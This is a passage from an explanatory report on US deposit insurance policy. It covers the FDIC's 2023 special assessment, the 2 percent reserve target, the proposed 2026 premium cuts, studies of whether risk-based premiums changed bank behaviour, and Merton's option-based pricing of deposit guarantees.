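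The FDIC rejected a charge based on the percentage of a bank's deposits that were uninsured. Such a charge would have tracked vulnerability more closely, but a small bank and a giant one with the same percentage could have owed the same dollar amount. A charge based on both the amount and the percentage of uninsured deposits would have avoided this but been more complicated.

Three custodial banks made a better case for considering risk when they asked to exclude deposits they had placed at the Federal Reserve from the assessment. A bank can withdraw that money immediately and at full value, so it can repay those depositors without selling anything at a loss. Silicon Valley Bank failed because it had combined uninsured deposits with long-term bonds. The FDIC refused the exclusion because, in its view, a bank's benefit from the rescue depended on its deposits and not on how it had used them.

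Another commenter proposed adjusting the rate for capital and interest rate risk, which would have made the surviving banks most like Silicon Valley Bank pay more. The final rate did not adjust for either. The two banks that caused the loss paid none of the special assessment, which fits Ellis's objection to charging after a failure.

A bank also could not lower its charge by becoming safer, because the FDIC based the charge on uninsured deposits at the end of 2022. Thirteen commenters wanted a later date, since some banks had lost uninsured deposits after the failures, but the FDIC kept the 2022 date because it best showed which banks had been vulnerable at the time of the rescue. The charge could encourage banks to become safer only if they thought the FDIC might use a similar formula after the next rescue.

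Most of the 312 comment letters supported the plan, including the $5 billion deduction, and most commenters wanted community banks to be exempt. These banks had little to do with the loss, and many had few uninsured deposits. But the panic affected them too, since uninsured deposits fell at banks of every size that quarter. If the FDIC had instead charged every bank on its regular premium base, the rate would have been 3.97 basis points a year for two years. A community bank with a base of $1 billion would have paid about $794,000 in total.

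The FDIC's board adopted the plan by three votes to two, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Special Assessment for March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023). Travis Hill, who voted against it, later became chairman and oversaw the 2025 changes. Edgens, writing for the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, supported those changes but called the 2023 plan flawed in several respects.

### Charging for the cover in advance

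The alternative is to charge banks before a crisis for protecting their uninsured deposits. If a loss of $16.7 billion occurred once every 20 years, an annual charge of about 1.3 basis points on the same $6.3 trillion of deposits would cover it, ignoring interest and growth. Silicon Valley Bank had roughly $150 billion of uninsured deposits, so it would have paid about $20 million a year. It would have contributed something, but too little to change how a bank of its size invested. To be a stronger deterrent, the charge would have to depend on how the bank used the deposits.

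Charging in advance would also make it harder to deny that the deposits are insured. Depositors who know that their bank pays for protection will expect it, and will have less reason to care how the bank is run. But they may already expect protection after 2023, and they currently pay nothing for it.

Some proposals would formally raise the coverage limit. In May 2023 the FDIC compared several options and favoured higher limits for business payment accounts, since a company cannot easily split its payroll among dozens of banks. Senator Bill Hagerty of Tennessee later introduced a bill to insure up to $10 million in checking accounts that pay no interest.

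The American Action Forum's primer argues that the bill would remove one of the few remaining checks on banks, monitoring by large depositors. Silicon Valley Bank's failure only weakly supports that argument. Its depositors had a great deal to lose, but they let the bank build up its bond holdings for years, and then nearly all of them tried to withdraw their money within two days. If Congress does expand coverage, the primer favors temporary guarantees for accounts that businesses use to pay employees and suppliers, with strict time limits and premiums that cover the full cost.

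As in 1980, a higher limit would increase the FDIC's obligations without raising its income, unless the agency raised rates too. The FDIC insured about $10.9 trillion of deposits in mid-2026. Insuring another $1 trillion would lower the reserve ratio from 1.48 to about 1.36 percent, barely above the legal minimum.

Few of these proposals have made much progress in Congress, according to the primer.

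## The 2 percent reserve target and the premium cuts proposed in 2026

The FDIC chose its 2 percent target in 2010, while the fund still had a negative balance. Premiums in 2009, including the special assessment, had exceeded 140 percent of the banking industry's profits, compared with an average of 22 percent from 1987 to 1992. The agency wanted to know what steady premium would have carried the fund through both crises without such increases. Lee Davison, an FDIC historian, and Ashley Carreon, a research assistant, calculated this in a study in the agency's quarterly journal (FDIC 2010).

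### Sixty years at a steady rate

Davison and Carreon simulated a fund that ran from 1950 to 2010. For each year they took the actual premium base, which was then domestic deposits, and the FDIC's actual losses and expenses. They left out the rebates and special assessments of the period and charged banks one constant average rate:

new balance = old balance + (rate × premium base) + interest − losses and expenses

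The interest estimate assumed that the fund kept 35 percent of its money in six-month Treasury securities and the rest in securities maturing in one to five years. It also assumed that if the FDIC's charge for losses rose two years in a row, all new money went into six-month securities until conditions improved.

They then looked for the rate at which the fund would just reach zero in 2009, its worst year, without going below zero in the earlier crisis. That rate depended on how much money the FDIC gave back to banks in good years.

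| Policy | Constant rate (basis points) | Peak reserve ratio before the 1980s crisis | Peak reserve ratio before the 2008 crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return nothing | 7.44 | 2.48% | 2.03% |
| Return everything above 1.5 percent | 21.96 | 1.50% | 1.50% |
| Pay limited dividends from 2 percent | 8.45 | 2.24% | 1.98% |
| Lower the rate from 2 percent | 8.47 | 2.31% | 2.01% |

Capping the fund at 1.5 percent nearly tripled the necessary rate. Banks would have got much of the money back in quiet years, and in some years more than they had paid. But in a crisis, a bank with $1 billion of deposits would have owed the full $2.2 million a year, compared with about $850,000 under the last policy. Returning no money to banks required the lowest rate but let the fund grow without limit.

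The last two policies cost banks almost the same. Under limited dividends, banks received a quarter of the money above a 2 percent reserve ratio and half of any money above 2.5 percent. Under lower rates, premiums fell by a quarter when the ratio reached 2 percent and by half at 2.5 percent. The FDIC preferred lower rates because they made premiums less volatile. A dividend as large as a bank's premium would also cancel the charge for its risk and the incentive that charge creates, so Davison and Carreon limited each bank's dividend to half of its annual premium.

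Rerunning the last policy with the larger premium base that Congress had just adopted reduced the necessary rate to 5.29 basis points, and the reserve ratio peaked at 2.27 and 1.95 percent.

A 2 percent fund is less cautious than it may sound. The simulated fund dropped to zero in 2009, and slightly larger losses would have made it negative. Davison and Carreon also left out the cost of the thrift crisis, which fell on another insurer and on taxpayers. They acknowledged that including it would have required a much higher ratio. The FDIC's fund now covers thrifts too. Davison and Carreon also chose each rate knowing what the losses would be, which no real insurer can do.

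The FDIC can protect depositors with a fund much smaller than the 2 percent target, as it did from 2009 to 2011, when the fund's balance was below zero. The target is meant to spare banks large premium increases in a crisis, which requires a larger fund.

### Lower rates instead of dividends

The FDIC could aim for a 2 percent fund only because the Dodd-Frank Act had just removed the 1.50 percent ceiling. The FDIC proposed its plan in *Assessment Dividends, Assessment Rates and Designated Reserve Ratio* (October 2010). It set the target at 2 percent for 2011 and suspended dividends indefinitely.

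Instead of paying dividends, the board adopted premium rates that would fall when the reserve ratio reached 1.15, 2 and 2.5 percent. The first cut came in 2016 and ended the higher rates charged during the recovery. The next was not due until the ratio reached 2 percent. The legal minimum was 1.35 percent, so banks would keep paying the same rates for some time after the fund met it.

Bankers had reason to like the plan. At a meeting the FDIC held in September 2010, bank executives and trade groups all said they favoured steady premiums and objected to high ones in a crisis. But steady premiums require banks to pay even when nothing is going wrong. In a memo that year, FDIC staff mentioned calls for lower rates or larger dividends "at the expense of prudent fund management."

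Davison and Carreon found reports of banks seeking lower premiums as early as 1936, two years after deposit insurance began. In 1940 a prominent banker wanted to cut the rate from 8.3 to 6.25 basis points, arguing that the fund, which then held $496 million, could meet demands "even of crisis proportions." In 1946 the New Jersey Bankers Association proposed that banks pay nothing while the fund exceeded $1 billion. The reserve ratio had been just under 2 percent when the United States entered the Second World War, so reaching the present 2 percent target would not necessarily end calls for lower premiums.

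### The shortfall of 2020

The reserve ratio fell back below 1.35 percent in the second quarter of 2020. Hill (2025), in *Statement on the Deposit Insurance Fund Restoration Plan Semiannual Update*, attributed the drop to the surge in insured deposits that followed pandemic stimulus, and bank failures had little to do with it.

The law makes no exception for a shortfall caused by deposit growth, so the FDIC had to adopt a plan to restore the reserve ratio to 1.35 percent by September 2028. The FDIC's *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates* (2022), adopted that October, raised every bank's rate by 2 basis points from January 2023. For an established small bank with a premium base of $1 billion, the lowest possible premium rose from $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and the highest from $3.0 million to $3.2 million.

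The increase was also meant to move the fund towards the 2 percent target. FDIC staff (2022) wrote in a memo to the board that the new rates would remain until the ratio reached 2 percent, "absent further Board action." Rohit Chopra, who sat on the board as head of the federal consumer finance agency, supported the increase. He argued in *Statement of Director Chopra on Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates Final Rule* that a modest rise made a much larger one before the 2028 deadline far less likely. He also wanted the riskiest banks to pay more, and a framework that would make changes in premiums countercyclical rather than procyclical, as they had been in earlier decades.

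Three large banks failed within a few months in 2023, but the fund's reserve ratio rose from 1.21 percent in June 2024 to 1.36 percent in June 2025, passing the required minimum more than three years before the deadline, according to Reg Report's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025). The fund grew by $16.1 billion over that year, mostly from premiums, while insured deposits barely changed. If deposits had grown by 4 percent, the ratio would have been about 1.31 percent, below the minimum.

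Hill, then the acting chairman, suggested in 2025 that the FDIC measure the fund against the premium base instead of insured deposits. He pointed out that the agency charged banks on one quantity and judged its fund by another, Banking Dive reported. His measure would have the clear advantage of not changing when customers move money from insured to uninsured accounts, as they did in the second quarter of 2026. The present ratio improves when that happens, although banks owe as much as before. But his measure would also stay the same if Congress raised the coverage limit, even though the FDIC would then have more deposits to protect. The 2 percent target would also need recalculating, because the fund is now roughly 0.75 percent of the premium base.

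### The proposal of June 2026

By the first quarter of 2026 the reserve ratio was 1.43 percent, the highest in at least 20 years, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026). On June 25 the FDIC's three board members voted unanimously to propose lower premiums.

The proposal would cut small banks' rates by 2 basis points, undoing the 2023 increase. It would cut rates for large and highly complex banks by 1 basis point and let them earn a further discount of up to 1 basis point. It would also raise the asset threshold between small and large banks from $10 billion to $30 billion and adjust it for inflation.

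The new threshold would move 76 banks from the large-bank scorecard to the statistical model for small banks, saving them about $129 million a year, or an average of $1.7 million each. Some could pay more, and any of them could choose to stay on the scorecard for another two years. In 2011 the FDIC thought that using data from small banks would misprice the risks of large ones, and a bank with $25 billion of assets is much larger than most of those whose failures shaped the small-bank model. One benefit of the change is that the small-bank model charges for rapid growth in total assets, which the scorecard largely leaves out.

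The discount for large banks, called a resolution readiness adjustment, has two halves of 0.5 basis points each. To earn one half, a bank would have to pass a test. After at least four weeks' notice, it would have 48 hours to fill a virtual data room, an online store of documents that potential buyers would need if the bank failed. A bank that left anything out would get no discount. To earn the other half, a bank would agree to give the FDIC temporary access to its data on deposits, loans and accounts so that the agency could build systems to handle a sudden failure.

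The discount for data access would start soon after a bank signed up, although the FDIC expects to need four years to finish its first round of work with participating banks. A bank that later refused access would have to repay the discount. The discount for the test would start only after all the banks in the first group had taken the test, which could take a year.

A large bank with a premium base of $100 billion would save $10 million a year from the general cut, and another $10 million if it earned both halves of the discount. In principle, the discount fits risk-based pricing, because a bank that the FDIC can sell quickly should cost the fund less when it fails. The size of the discount is harder to justify for a safe bank. If the bank had a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the full discount would match the expected saving only if readiness for a quick sale cut the cost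 of failure by 10 percent of the premium base. By comparison, Silicon Valley Bank's entire loss was about 8.5 percent of its assets. For a bank with a 0.5 percent chance of failing, readiness would have to save only 2 percent of the base, which is more plausible.

Some of the proposed premium cuts would reward banks for doing voluntarily what the FDIC can now require. A companion proposal would end compulsory tests of whether large banks can provide such information. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, suggests that the FDIC wanted a firmer legal basis for the tests. Critics, including Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould, an FDIC board member, had questioned the agency's authority to make banks plan for their own failure. The firm also notes that the proposal gives little detail on how data access would work and does not discuss cybersecurity or privacy risks.

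### Reasons for the cut

Hill justified the lower rates by pointing to the fund's recovery since 2020, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC proposes to adjust assessment methodologies, rate schedules* (2026). He also wanted to free up capital and make large banks easier and cheaper to wind down, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (2026).

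The American Bankers Association commended the FDIC for the plan. The Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade group for small banks, supported the 2-point cut and said it had long wanted lower premiums for community banks once the ratio reached 1.35 percent (ICBA 2026). Summers, of the Kansas City Fed, estimates that established community banks' annual premiums would fall from $1.6 billion to $1.1 billion, and suggests they could use the savings for technology or more lending.

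The FDIC estimated that banks would save about $4 billion a year in total, roughly a third of what they now pay, if every large bank earned the full discount. Within each group, every bank's rate would fall by the same number of basis points, so the safest small banks would save 40 percent and the riskiest about 6 percent. The gap between their rates would stay at 27 basis points, so a small bank would still save as much by becoming safer as it does now.

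In mid-2026, with the reserve ratio at 1.48 percent, the fund held about $14 billion more than the legal minimum of 1.35 percent of insured deposits. The 2023 increase of 2 basis points had raised about the same amount by then, judging by the FDIC's estimates of what removing it would cost. Without the increase, the ratio would have been close to the minimum even after three quiet years.

The FDIC's estimates also imply that banks now pay an average of about 5.7 basis points, slightly more than the 5.29 that Davison and Carreon calculated for the new premium base. The cuts would lower the average to about 3.7 if every large bank earned the full discount, and to 4.4 if none did. Davison and Carreon's simulation allowed lower rates only once reserves reached 2 percent. In a separate test on the old premium base, they found that halving rates at 1.5 percent would have required banks to pay 12.32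 basis points the rest of the time, compared with 8.73 if the same cut waited until 2 percent. Interest rates, deposits and losses will differ from those of 1950 to 2010, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that lower premiums now would make higher ones in the next crisis more likely.

### How long 2 percent would take

In mid-2026 the fund was about $57 billion short of the 2 percent target. It had grown by almost $16 billion in a year, of which roughly $5 billion was interest. The table projects the fund forward from there, assuming it earns 3 percent a year, its other income grows in line with insured deposits, and no bank failure costs it anything.

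| Annual growth in insured deposits | Years to 2 percent at current rates | Years to 2 percent with the full cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 4% | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 6% | 11 | more than 50 |

Insured deposits grew by about 2 percent in the year to mid-2026. If that rate continued, the cuts would delay reaching the target by only two years. At 6 percent growth, nearly all of the fund's reduced income would go towards keeping up with deposits. Even the shorter estimates of the time needed to reach the target depend on many years without costly failures. Losses as large relative to insured deposits as those of 2008 and 2009 would now come to about $250 billion, more than the fund would hold at the 2 percent target.

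The cut for large banks would apply while the reserve ratio was below 2 percent, according to ICBA's *FDIC proposes reducing DIF assessments for community banks* (2026). The FDIC would therefore lower the rates meant to bring the fund to its target.

Comments on the proposal closed on August 31, 2026, and the FDIC does not appear to have adopted a final rule by early December. The board had kept the reserve target at 2 percent for 2026, and on November 17 it unanimously approved a notice on the target for 2027. EconoTimes' *FDIC Board Approves Custodial Deposit Rulemaking and 2027 Ratio Notice* (2026) reported the vote but not the 2027 figure.

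### A comparison with 1996

The 2026 proposal is much milder than the zero rate of 1996. The safest small banks would still pay an initial rate of 3 basis points, or $300,000 a year on a base of $1 billion, and all banks together would pay about $8 billion a year. New banks would pay from the start, and a bank that grew would pay more because its premium base would be larger. The FDIC would remain legally free to raise rates again, whereas the 1996 act took that decision away from it for a decade.

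In 1995, the FDIC's board could say that the law required it to hold the fund at its target of 1.25 percent. In 2026, by contrast, the fund was well below its target, and Hill's board chose to propose a cut although it could legally have left premiums alone.

Both cuts, though, followed the fund's recovery to a ratio set by law, at a time when few banks were failing. In 1995 banks argued that anything above 1.25 percent belonged to them. The ICBA treats 1.35 percent, which Congress set as a minimum, as the point at which premiums should fall. The 2010 plan was supposed to prevent this by making banks wait for lower premiums until the fund reached 2 percent, and the 2022 rates repeated that condition. But the FDIC's board made both decisions, and a later board could change them by majority vote.

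## Whether risk-based premiums changed what banks did

The 2026 proposal would leave the riskiest small banks paying a rate 27 basis points higher than the safest. If the FDIC ranks banks correctly, that gap would make risky banks pay more of their own insurance cost, but it would make banks safer only if they respond by taking less risk.

The failure rates in the FDIC's nine cells are good evidence that the FDIC ranked banks well by risk, but not that banks changed their behavior in response to risk-based premiums. They cover 1985 to 2000, and every bank paid the same premium rate for the first eight of those years. A bank's capital and rating predicted failure even when they had no effect on its premium.

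### Why the response is hard to measure

Comparing banks before and after January 1993, when risk-based premiums began, would not separate the effect of the premiums from that of supervision. The capital categories used to set the premiums had taken effect a month earlier, and supervisors used the same categories to decide which banks to restrict or close. Suppose a bank with $1 billion of deposits raised its capital from 4.8 to 5.2 percent of its assets that year and so became well capitalized. It would have saved $300,000 a year in premiums, but it would also have moved further from supervisors' restrictions, and nobody could tell which mattered more to its managers. *Insurance Pricing Distortions and Moral Hazard* gives this overlap as the reason the effect of the 1993 premiums would be hard to isolate.

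The share of banks in the safest cell rose over the next two years, but record profits alone could explain the increase.

For the following decade most banks paid nothing, which Garnett and colleagues conclude severely limited their incentive to be prudent.

Comparing banks that pay different premiums at the same time does not show whether the premiums changed what the banks did, because riskier banks pay more. The better studies compare banks whose premiums differed for some reason other than their own risk.

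### Insured banks and foreign branches in 2011

The change in the premium base in April 2011 created one such difference. US-chartered banks began to pay premiums on wholesale borrowing as well as deposits. Most US branches of foreign banks paid nothing because they have no deposit insurance. Kreicher, McCauley and McGuire (2013) compared the two groups in *The 2011 FDIC assessment on banks' managed liabilities*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements.

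At the time, a bank could borrow overnight for less than the 0.25 percent that the Federal Reserve paid on reserves, the money banks keep at the Fed. The table shows a year's profit from borrowing $1 billion at 0.18 percent and keeping it at the Fed, with a premium of 0.10 percent.

| | Insured US bank | Uninsured foreign branch |
|---|---|---|
| Interest from the Fed | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
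| Interest to the lender | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Premium | $1.0 million | nothing |
| Profit | −$0.3 million | $0.7 million |

Insured banks responded by offering lower interest on overnight loans from other lenders. Overnight rates fell by about 5 to 10 basis points, so lenders such as money market funds bore much of the cost of the new premiums.

Insured banks also funded themselves more with deposits. Between September 2010 and mid-2012, deposits rose from 66.7 to 73.6 percent of US-chartered banks' assets, an unprecedented increase. The five largest banks, which had relied most on wholesale funding, raised their deposit share by almost 20 percentage points. Foreign banks' uninsured branches showed no similar shift.

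Premiums probably caused only part of this. Between November 2010 and June 2011 the Fed bought about $600 billion of Treasury bonds. When a household sells a bond to the Fed, the money goes into the household's bank account, and households added $240 billion to their deposits in that period. The government also insured some checking accounts without limit until the end of 2012. The share of deposits had already been rising since late 2008.

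The evidence on reserves is easier to interpret because the Fed had made similar purchases before the base changed. Foreign banks' branches took between a quarter and a third of the reserves the Fed created from late 2008 to early 2010, and about two-thirds of those it created between September 2010 and mid-2012, although US-chartered banks had roughly seven times the branches' assets. After adjusting for each bank's size, home country and earlier reserves, Kreicher and colleagues found that reserves as a share of assets rose by 5 percentage points more at uninsured banks than at insured ones in the later period. They found no significant difference in the earlier period. Insured and uninsured offices of the same foreign bank showed the same pattern, though the estimates were less precise.

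Some of the activity the FDIC had begun to charge for therefore moved to institutions it could not charge. The share of US banking assets held by US branches of foreign banks reached a record. These branches funded their new reserves largely with dollars from their offices abroad, and their position with banks outside the United States swung by $525 billion in a year. Kreicher and colleagues call the overall effect on global financial stability "at best ambiguous," partly because foreign banks would find it harder to borrow from the Fed in a crisis.

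On one view, the shift from wholesale funding to deposits was a clear gain for US banks, because wholesale lenders withdraw their money faster than depositors do. The run on Silicon Valley Bank later showed that uninsured depositors can withdraw just as fast.

### Banks and thrifts at different prices

The 2011 study shows how banks responded to a wider assessment base, but not whether charging risky banks higher rates made them safer. The best evidence on that comes from the 18 months in 1995 and 1996 when bank fund members paid far less than thrift fund members with the same capital and ratings.

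*Insurance Pricing Distortions and Moral Hazard*, by FDIC economist George Shoukry, compares 539 members of the bank fund with 565 members of the thrift fund that were similar before the premium gap opened. In its first year, the gap lowered thrift-fund members' annual return on assets by about 16.5 basis points relative to bank-fund members, or a fifth of what they had been earning. The difference in premiums equaled roughly 16 to 19 basis points of assets before tax, so the thrift-fund members avoided little of it.

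Members of the thrift insurance fund tried to reduce their premiums by relying less on deposits. Their deposits fell by about 1.2 percentage points as a share of liabilities, relative to members of the bank fund. Almost all the replacement money came from the Federal Home Loan Banks, government-sponsored lenders whose secured loans were not counted in calculating premiums.

Thrift-fund members also held less cash and lent more. Their loans grew about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than those of bank-fund members, and their securities grew about 9 points slower. Shoukry interprets this as a search for yield, in which an institution tries to earn back a higher cost by holding assets that pay more. There was no strong sign that they moved into riskier types of loans, such as construction or commercial loans, or that more of their borrowers fell behind on payments.

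Bank-fund members paid less on average but faced a steeper penalty for becoming risky, so Shoukry also tested whether they became safer. Around the time of the gap, risky bank-fund members were more likely than risky thrift-fund members to move to a better premium category, and safe ones were less likely to move to a worse one. In most other quarters the two groups did not differ significantly. Some of the effect appeared just before the gap opened, perhaps because banks expected it.

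This is the most direct evidence that risk-based premiums restrain risk, but the rates are a reason to doubt it. The table shows, in basis points, how much a member's rate would have risen in 1996.

| Change | Bank fund | Thrift fund |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized, rating falls from 2 to 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rated 2, falls from well to adequately capitalized | 3 | 3 |
| Well capitalized, rating falls from 3 to 4 | 14 | 3 |
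| Well capitalized, rating falls from 2 to 4 | 17 | 6 |

In both funds, members one step from the safest cell paid 3 basis points more than members in it. At the end of 1995, about three-quarters of the bank-fund members outside that cell, and 70 percent of the thrift-fund members outside it, were one step away. The bank fund's rates rose more steeply than the thrift fund's only beyond that first step. Fear of falling further may have made some banks more careful, but other differences between banks and thrifts could also explain part of the result.

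Premium categories are also an imperfect measure of risk. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets, has capital equal to 4.9 percent of them ($49 million), and meets the other two tests for a well capitalized bank. If it sells $20 million of Treasury bonds and uses the money to repay some of its borrowing, its capital rises to 5.0 percent of its assets and its premium falls. This would count as an improvement under Shoukry's test, even though the bank kept all its risky loans and sold some of its safest assets.

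Shoukry also cites comparisons between countries, in research by Hovakimian, Kane and Laeven, among others, which found less moral hazard where deposit insurers charged by risk. However, countries able to charge by risk may also have better supervisors, which could explain some of the difference. At the end of 2018, fewer than half the members of the International Association of Deposit Insurers charged risk-based premiums.

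### Is the penalty larger than the gain?

A premium can deter a bank only if it costs more than the bank expects to gain from the extra risk. For example, a bank with a premium base of $1 billion might move $200 million from safe assets into riskier loans. The table shows how much more those loans would have to earn, after expected defaults, to cover various increases in the bank's premium. The rows for the period since 2016 are for an established small bank.

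| Increase in the bank's rate | Extra premium a year | Extra return needed on the new loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1993: rating falls from 2 to 3 (3 basis points) | $300,000 | 0.15 percentage points |
| 1993: safest to riskiest cell (8) | $800,000 | 0.40 points |
| Since 2016: lowest to highest rate while rated 1 or 2 (13) | $1.3 million | 0.65 points |
| Since 2016: lowest to highest rate of all (27) | $2.7 million | 1.35 points |

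If $200 million of new loans earned half a percentage point more than the old assets, the bank would gain $1 million a year. No penalty in the 1993 schedule would have offset that gain. Either of the increases since 2016 would, but only if the new loans moved the bank across most of the range.

The deterrent is weaker if the bank makes its whole business riskier. It could cover the full 8 basis points of 1993 by earning an extra 0.07 percentage points on its $1.1 billion of assets, and the full 27 basis points by earning an extra 0.25. A bank can also collect the higher interest for a year or more before an examiner lowers its rating.

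Shoukry is more optimistic and suggests that fairly small differences in premiums may be enough. If risk brings no extra profit on average, even a small penalty should discourage it. Among institutions that all paid 23 basis points between 1993 and mid-1995, a rating of 2 instead of 1 was associated with a return on assets only about 2 basis points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Institutions with more capital earned more.

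But profitable banks can also build capital more easily, so this comparison may understate what a bank could gain by taking risks. It also covers only institutions in the safest cell, and Shoukry acknowledges that some banks may differ from the average. A modest premium is more likely to influence a bank with plenty of its own capital at stake than one that is close to failure, like the thrifts that gambled in the 1980s.

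Premiums also tend to lag behind the value of the guarantee. *How do government guarantees affect deposit supply*, a finance paper, notes that the FDIC changes its premiums infrequently and sorts banks into broad groups. When a bank's risk rises, the value of its insurance can therefore increase by more than its premium does.

### When higher premiums encourage risk

Thrifts' search for yield in 1995 suggests that a higher premium could lead a bank to take more risk. Kim and Rezende (2019) tested this in *Deposit Insurance Premiums and Arbitrage*, using data from April 2011 to June 2016 on safe banks with assets of $100 million to $5 billion.

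The FDIC calculated a rate for each of these banks from the bank's risk measures, but charged at least 5 basis points. A bank whose calculated rate rose from 3 to 4 therefore still paid 5, while one whose rate rose from 6 to 7 paid one basis point more. If premiums affect behaviour, the relationship between a bank's calculated rate and its behaviour should change abruptly at 5.

Risk-based premiums changed banks' behavior. A 1-basis-point increase in the premium reduced the average bank's excess reserves from $6 million to $1 million and raised its overnight lending to other banks from $4 million to $17 million. *Deposit Insurance Premiums and Bank Risk* (Kim and Rezende, 2023), the later version of the study, describes this as a search for yield, because reserves carry no credit risk and loans to other banks carry some.

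These responses are very large for a charge of $100,000 on a base of $1 billion. They are also puzzling, because reserves and overnight loans both counted towards the premium base, so exchanging one for the other saved no premium. The average overnight loan also paid less interest than the Fed paid on reserves, so the exchange would have been profitable only if these banks charged more than the average rate. The direction of the effect is probably more reliable than its size. Overnight lending is also very different from the construction loans and mortgages that have caused banks to fail.

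Karels and Weber (2004), in *Do Deposit Insurance Premiums Affect Bank Risk-Taking?*, found that higher premiums were associated with more risk in data for 1972 to 1995, while the risk-based capital rules of the period were associated with less. They sorted more than 10,000 banks a year into 20 groups and measured risk by how much returns varied within each group, relative to the average return.

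For most of those years premiums were flat, so the study is mainly about the cost of insurance, not penalties for risk. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because bank failures reduced rebates and led Congress to raise premiums. The measure of risk, the standard deviation of returns divided by their average, can also mislead. If returns in a group of banks average 1 percent of assets with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent, the ratio is 0.5. A premium that lowers every bank's return by 0.15 points raises the ratio to 0.59, even if no bank changes its behavior. Karels and Weber include average returns in their model, which may only partly correct for this.

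After the 2011 base change, the premium may have reduced insured banks' risky lending by discouraging them from holding reserves, even if it pushed some small banks out of reserves and into overnight loans. Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *Quantitative easing and bank risk taking*, used exemptions from the premium to identify banks that ended up with more reserves for reasons unrelated to their lending plans. Those banks increased their lending faster, and a larger share of it went to riskier loans. Kandrac, Kokas and Kontonikas (2022), in *QE, Reserves and Search for Yield*, also found that banks with more reserves searched harder for yield.

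### Avoiding the premium without becoming safer

In 1995 and 1996 some institutions lowered their premiums by shifting deposits from the thrift fund to the cheaper bank fund. When a bank with deposits in both funds sold some of them, the rules used one formula to reduce the seller's thrift-fund total and another to increase the buyer's. In mid-1995 Home Savings of America sold more than $8 billion of deposits to Greenpoint. Home Savings' thrift-fund deposits fell by about $7 billion that year, but Greenpoint's rose by only about $3 billion after the sale. At 23 basis points, moving the other $4 billion to the bank fund would have saved about $9 million a year. Shoukry found that banks with deposits in both funds were especially likely to sell deposits while the premium gap lasted.

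Seven thrift companies, including TCF and Great Western, planned a simpler method. They applied to open banks at their existing branches, and the banks would offer higher interest to persuade the thrifts' customers to switch. Neither method would have made any loans safer, and the 1996 act removed the motive for using them.

Institutions also opposed closing gaps in the premium base. When the FDIC consulted on the base in the 1990s, it received 731 comments, according to *Should Bank Liability Structure Influence Deposit Insurance Pricing?* (2002). More than 60 percent appeared to be form letters objecting to premiums on Federal Home Loan Bank loans, which thrifts used to replace deposits. The base did not include those loans until 2011. Shoukry argues that banks now have fewer ways to avoid premiums, so his results may understate how strongly today's premiums discourage risk. But even a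 wider base does not apply to institutions outside the system, such as the foreign branches that gained in 2011.

### Funding and lending

There is strong evidence that premiums affect funding. Thrifts in 1995 and large banks in 2011 moved towards cheaper funding within a few quarters, and the foreign branches provide a comparison group that did not pay the new charge. An insurer that excludes one kind of funding from its premium base should expect banks to use more of it.

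The main evidence that premiums reduce the risk of banks' assets is Shoukry's finding about premium categories. A steeper penalty plausibly made some banks protect their capital and ratings. But the finding does not establish that they chose safer borrowers, and the 8-basis-point range of 1993 was probably too narrow to make many of them do so. The wider range since 2016 gives banks a stronger incentive to choose safer borrowers, though none of these studies tests its effect on lending.

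## Pricing bank failures that happen together

The FDIC sets each bank's rate from that bank's own accounts and ratings. Two banks with the same score pay the same rate, even if one would fail only through its own mistakes and the other would fail in a recession along with fifty more. Many economists think the second bank should pay more. Their argument builds on a standard method of pricing insurance for a single bank.

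### A deposit guarantee as a put option

*An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (Merton, 1977) showed that a deposit guarantee is the same kind of contract as a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price on a certain date. An investor with a put on a share at $100 can sell the share for $100 even if it has fallen to $70, and whoever sold her the option loses $30. If the share is worth more than $100, she has no use for the option.

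Suppose a bank has $1.08 billion of assets and $1 billion of fully insured deposits, and supervisors will inspect it in a year. If its assets are then worth $950 million, the insurer pays depositors $1 billion, takes over the assets and loses $50 million. If the assets are worth more than $1 billion, the insurer loses nothing and the shareholders keep the difference. In effect, the shareholders hold the right to sell the bank's assets to the insurer for $1 billion.

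Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published a formula for pricing options in 1973, and Merton applied it to the guarantee. The fair premium per dollar of deposits is:

premium = N(h₂) − (V ÷ D) × N(h₁)

h₁ = (ln(D ÷ V) − σ²T ÷ 2) ÷ (σ√T)

h₂ = h₁ + σ√T

V is the market value of the bank's assets today. D is its deposits, which earn the interest rate on safe government debt. T is the number of years until the inspection. σ is the volatility of the assets, meaning the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in their value. N(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) falls below x, and ln is the natural logarithm.

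If the bank's assets have a volatility of 3 percent, h₁ is −2.58 and h₂ is −2.55. N(h₁) is then 0.004935 and N(h₂) is 0.00538, so the premium is 0.00538 − 1.08 × 0.004935 = 0.00005, which is half a basis point, or about $50,000 a year. The table gives the fair premium in basis points for other cases.

| Assets as a share of deposits | Volatility of 3% | Volatility of 4% | Volatility of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
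| 108% | 0.5 | 4.3 | 13.9 |
| 105% | 6.7 | 22.1 | 44.7 |

### How small errors become large ones

Raising volatility from 3 to 5 percent multiplies the first bank's fair premium by about 27. An insurer would therefore need to measure volatility very precisely, but it cannot observe volatility directly because most bank loans do not trade.

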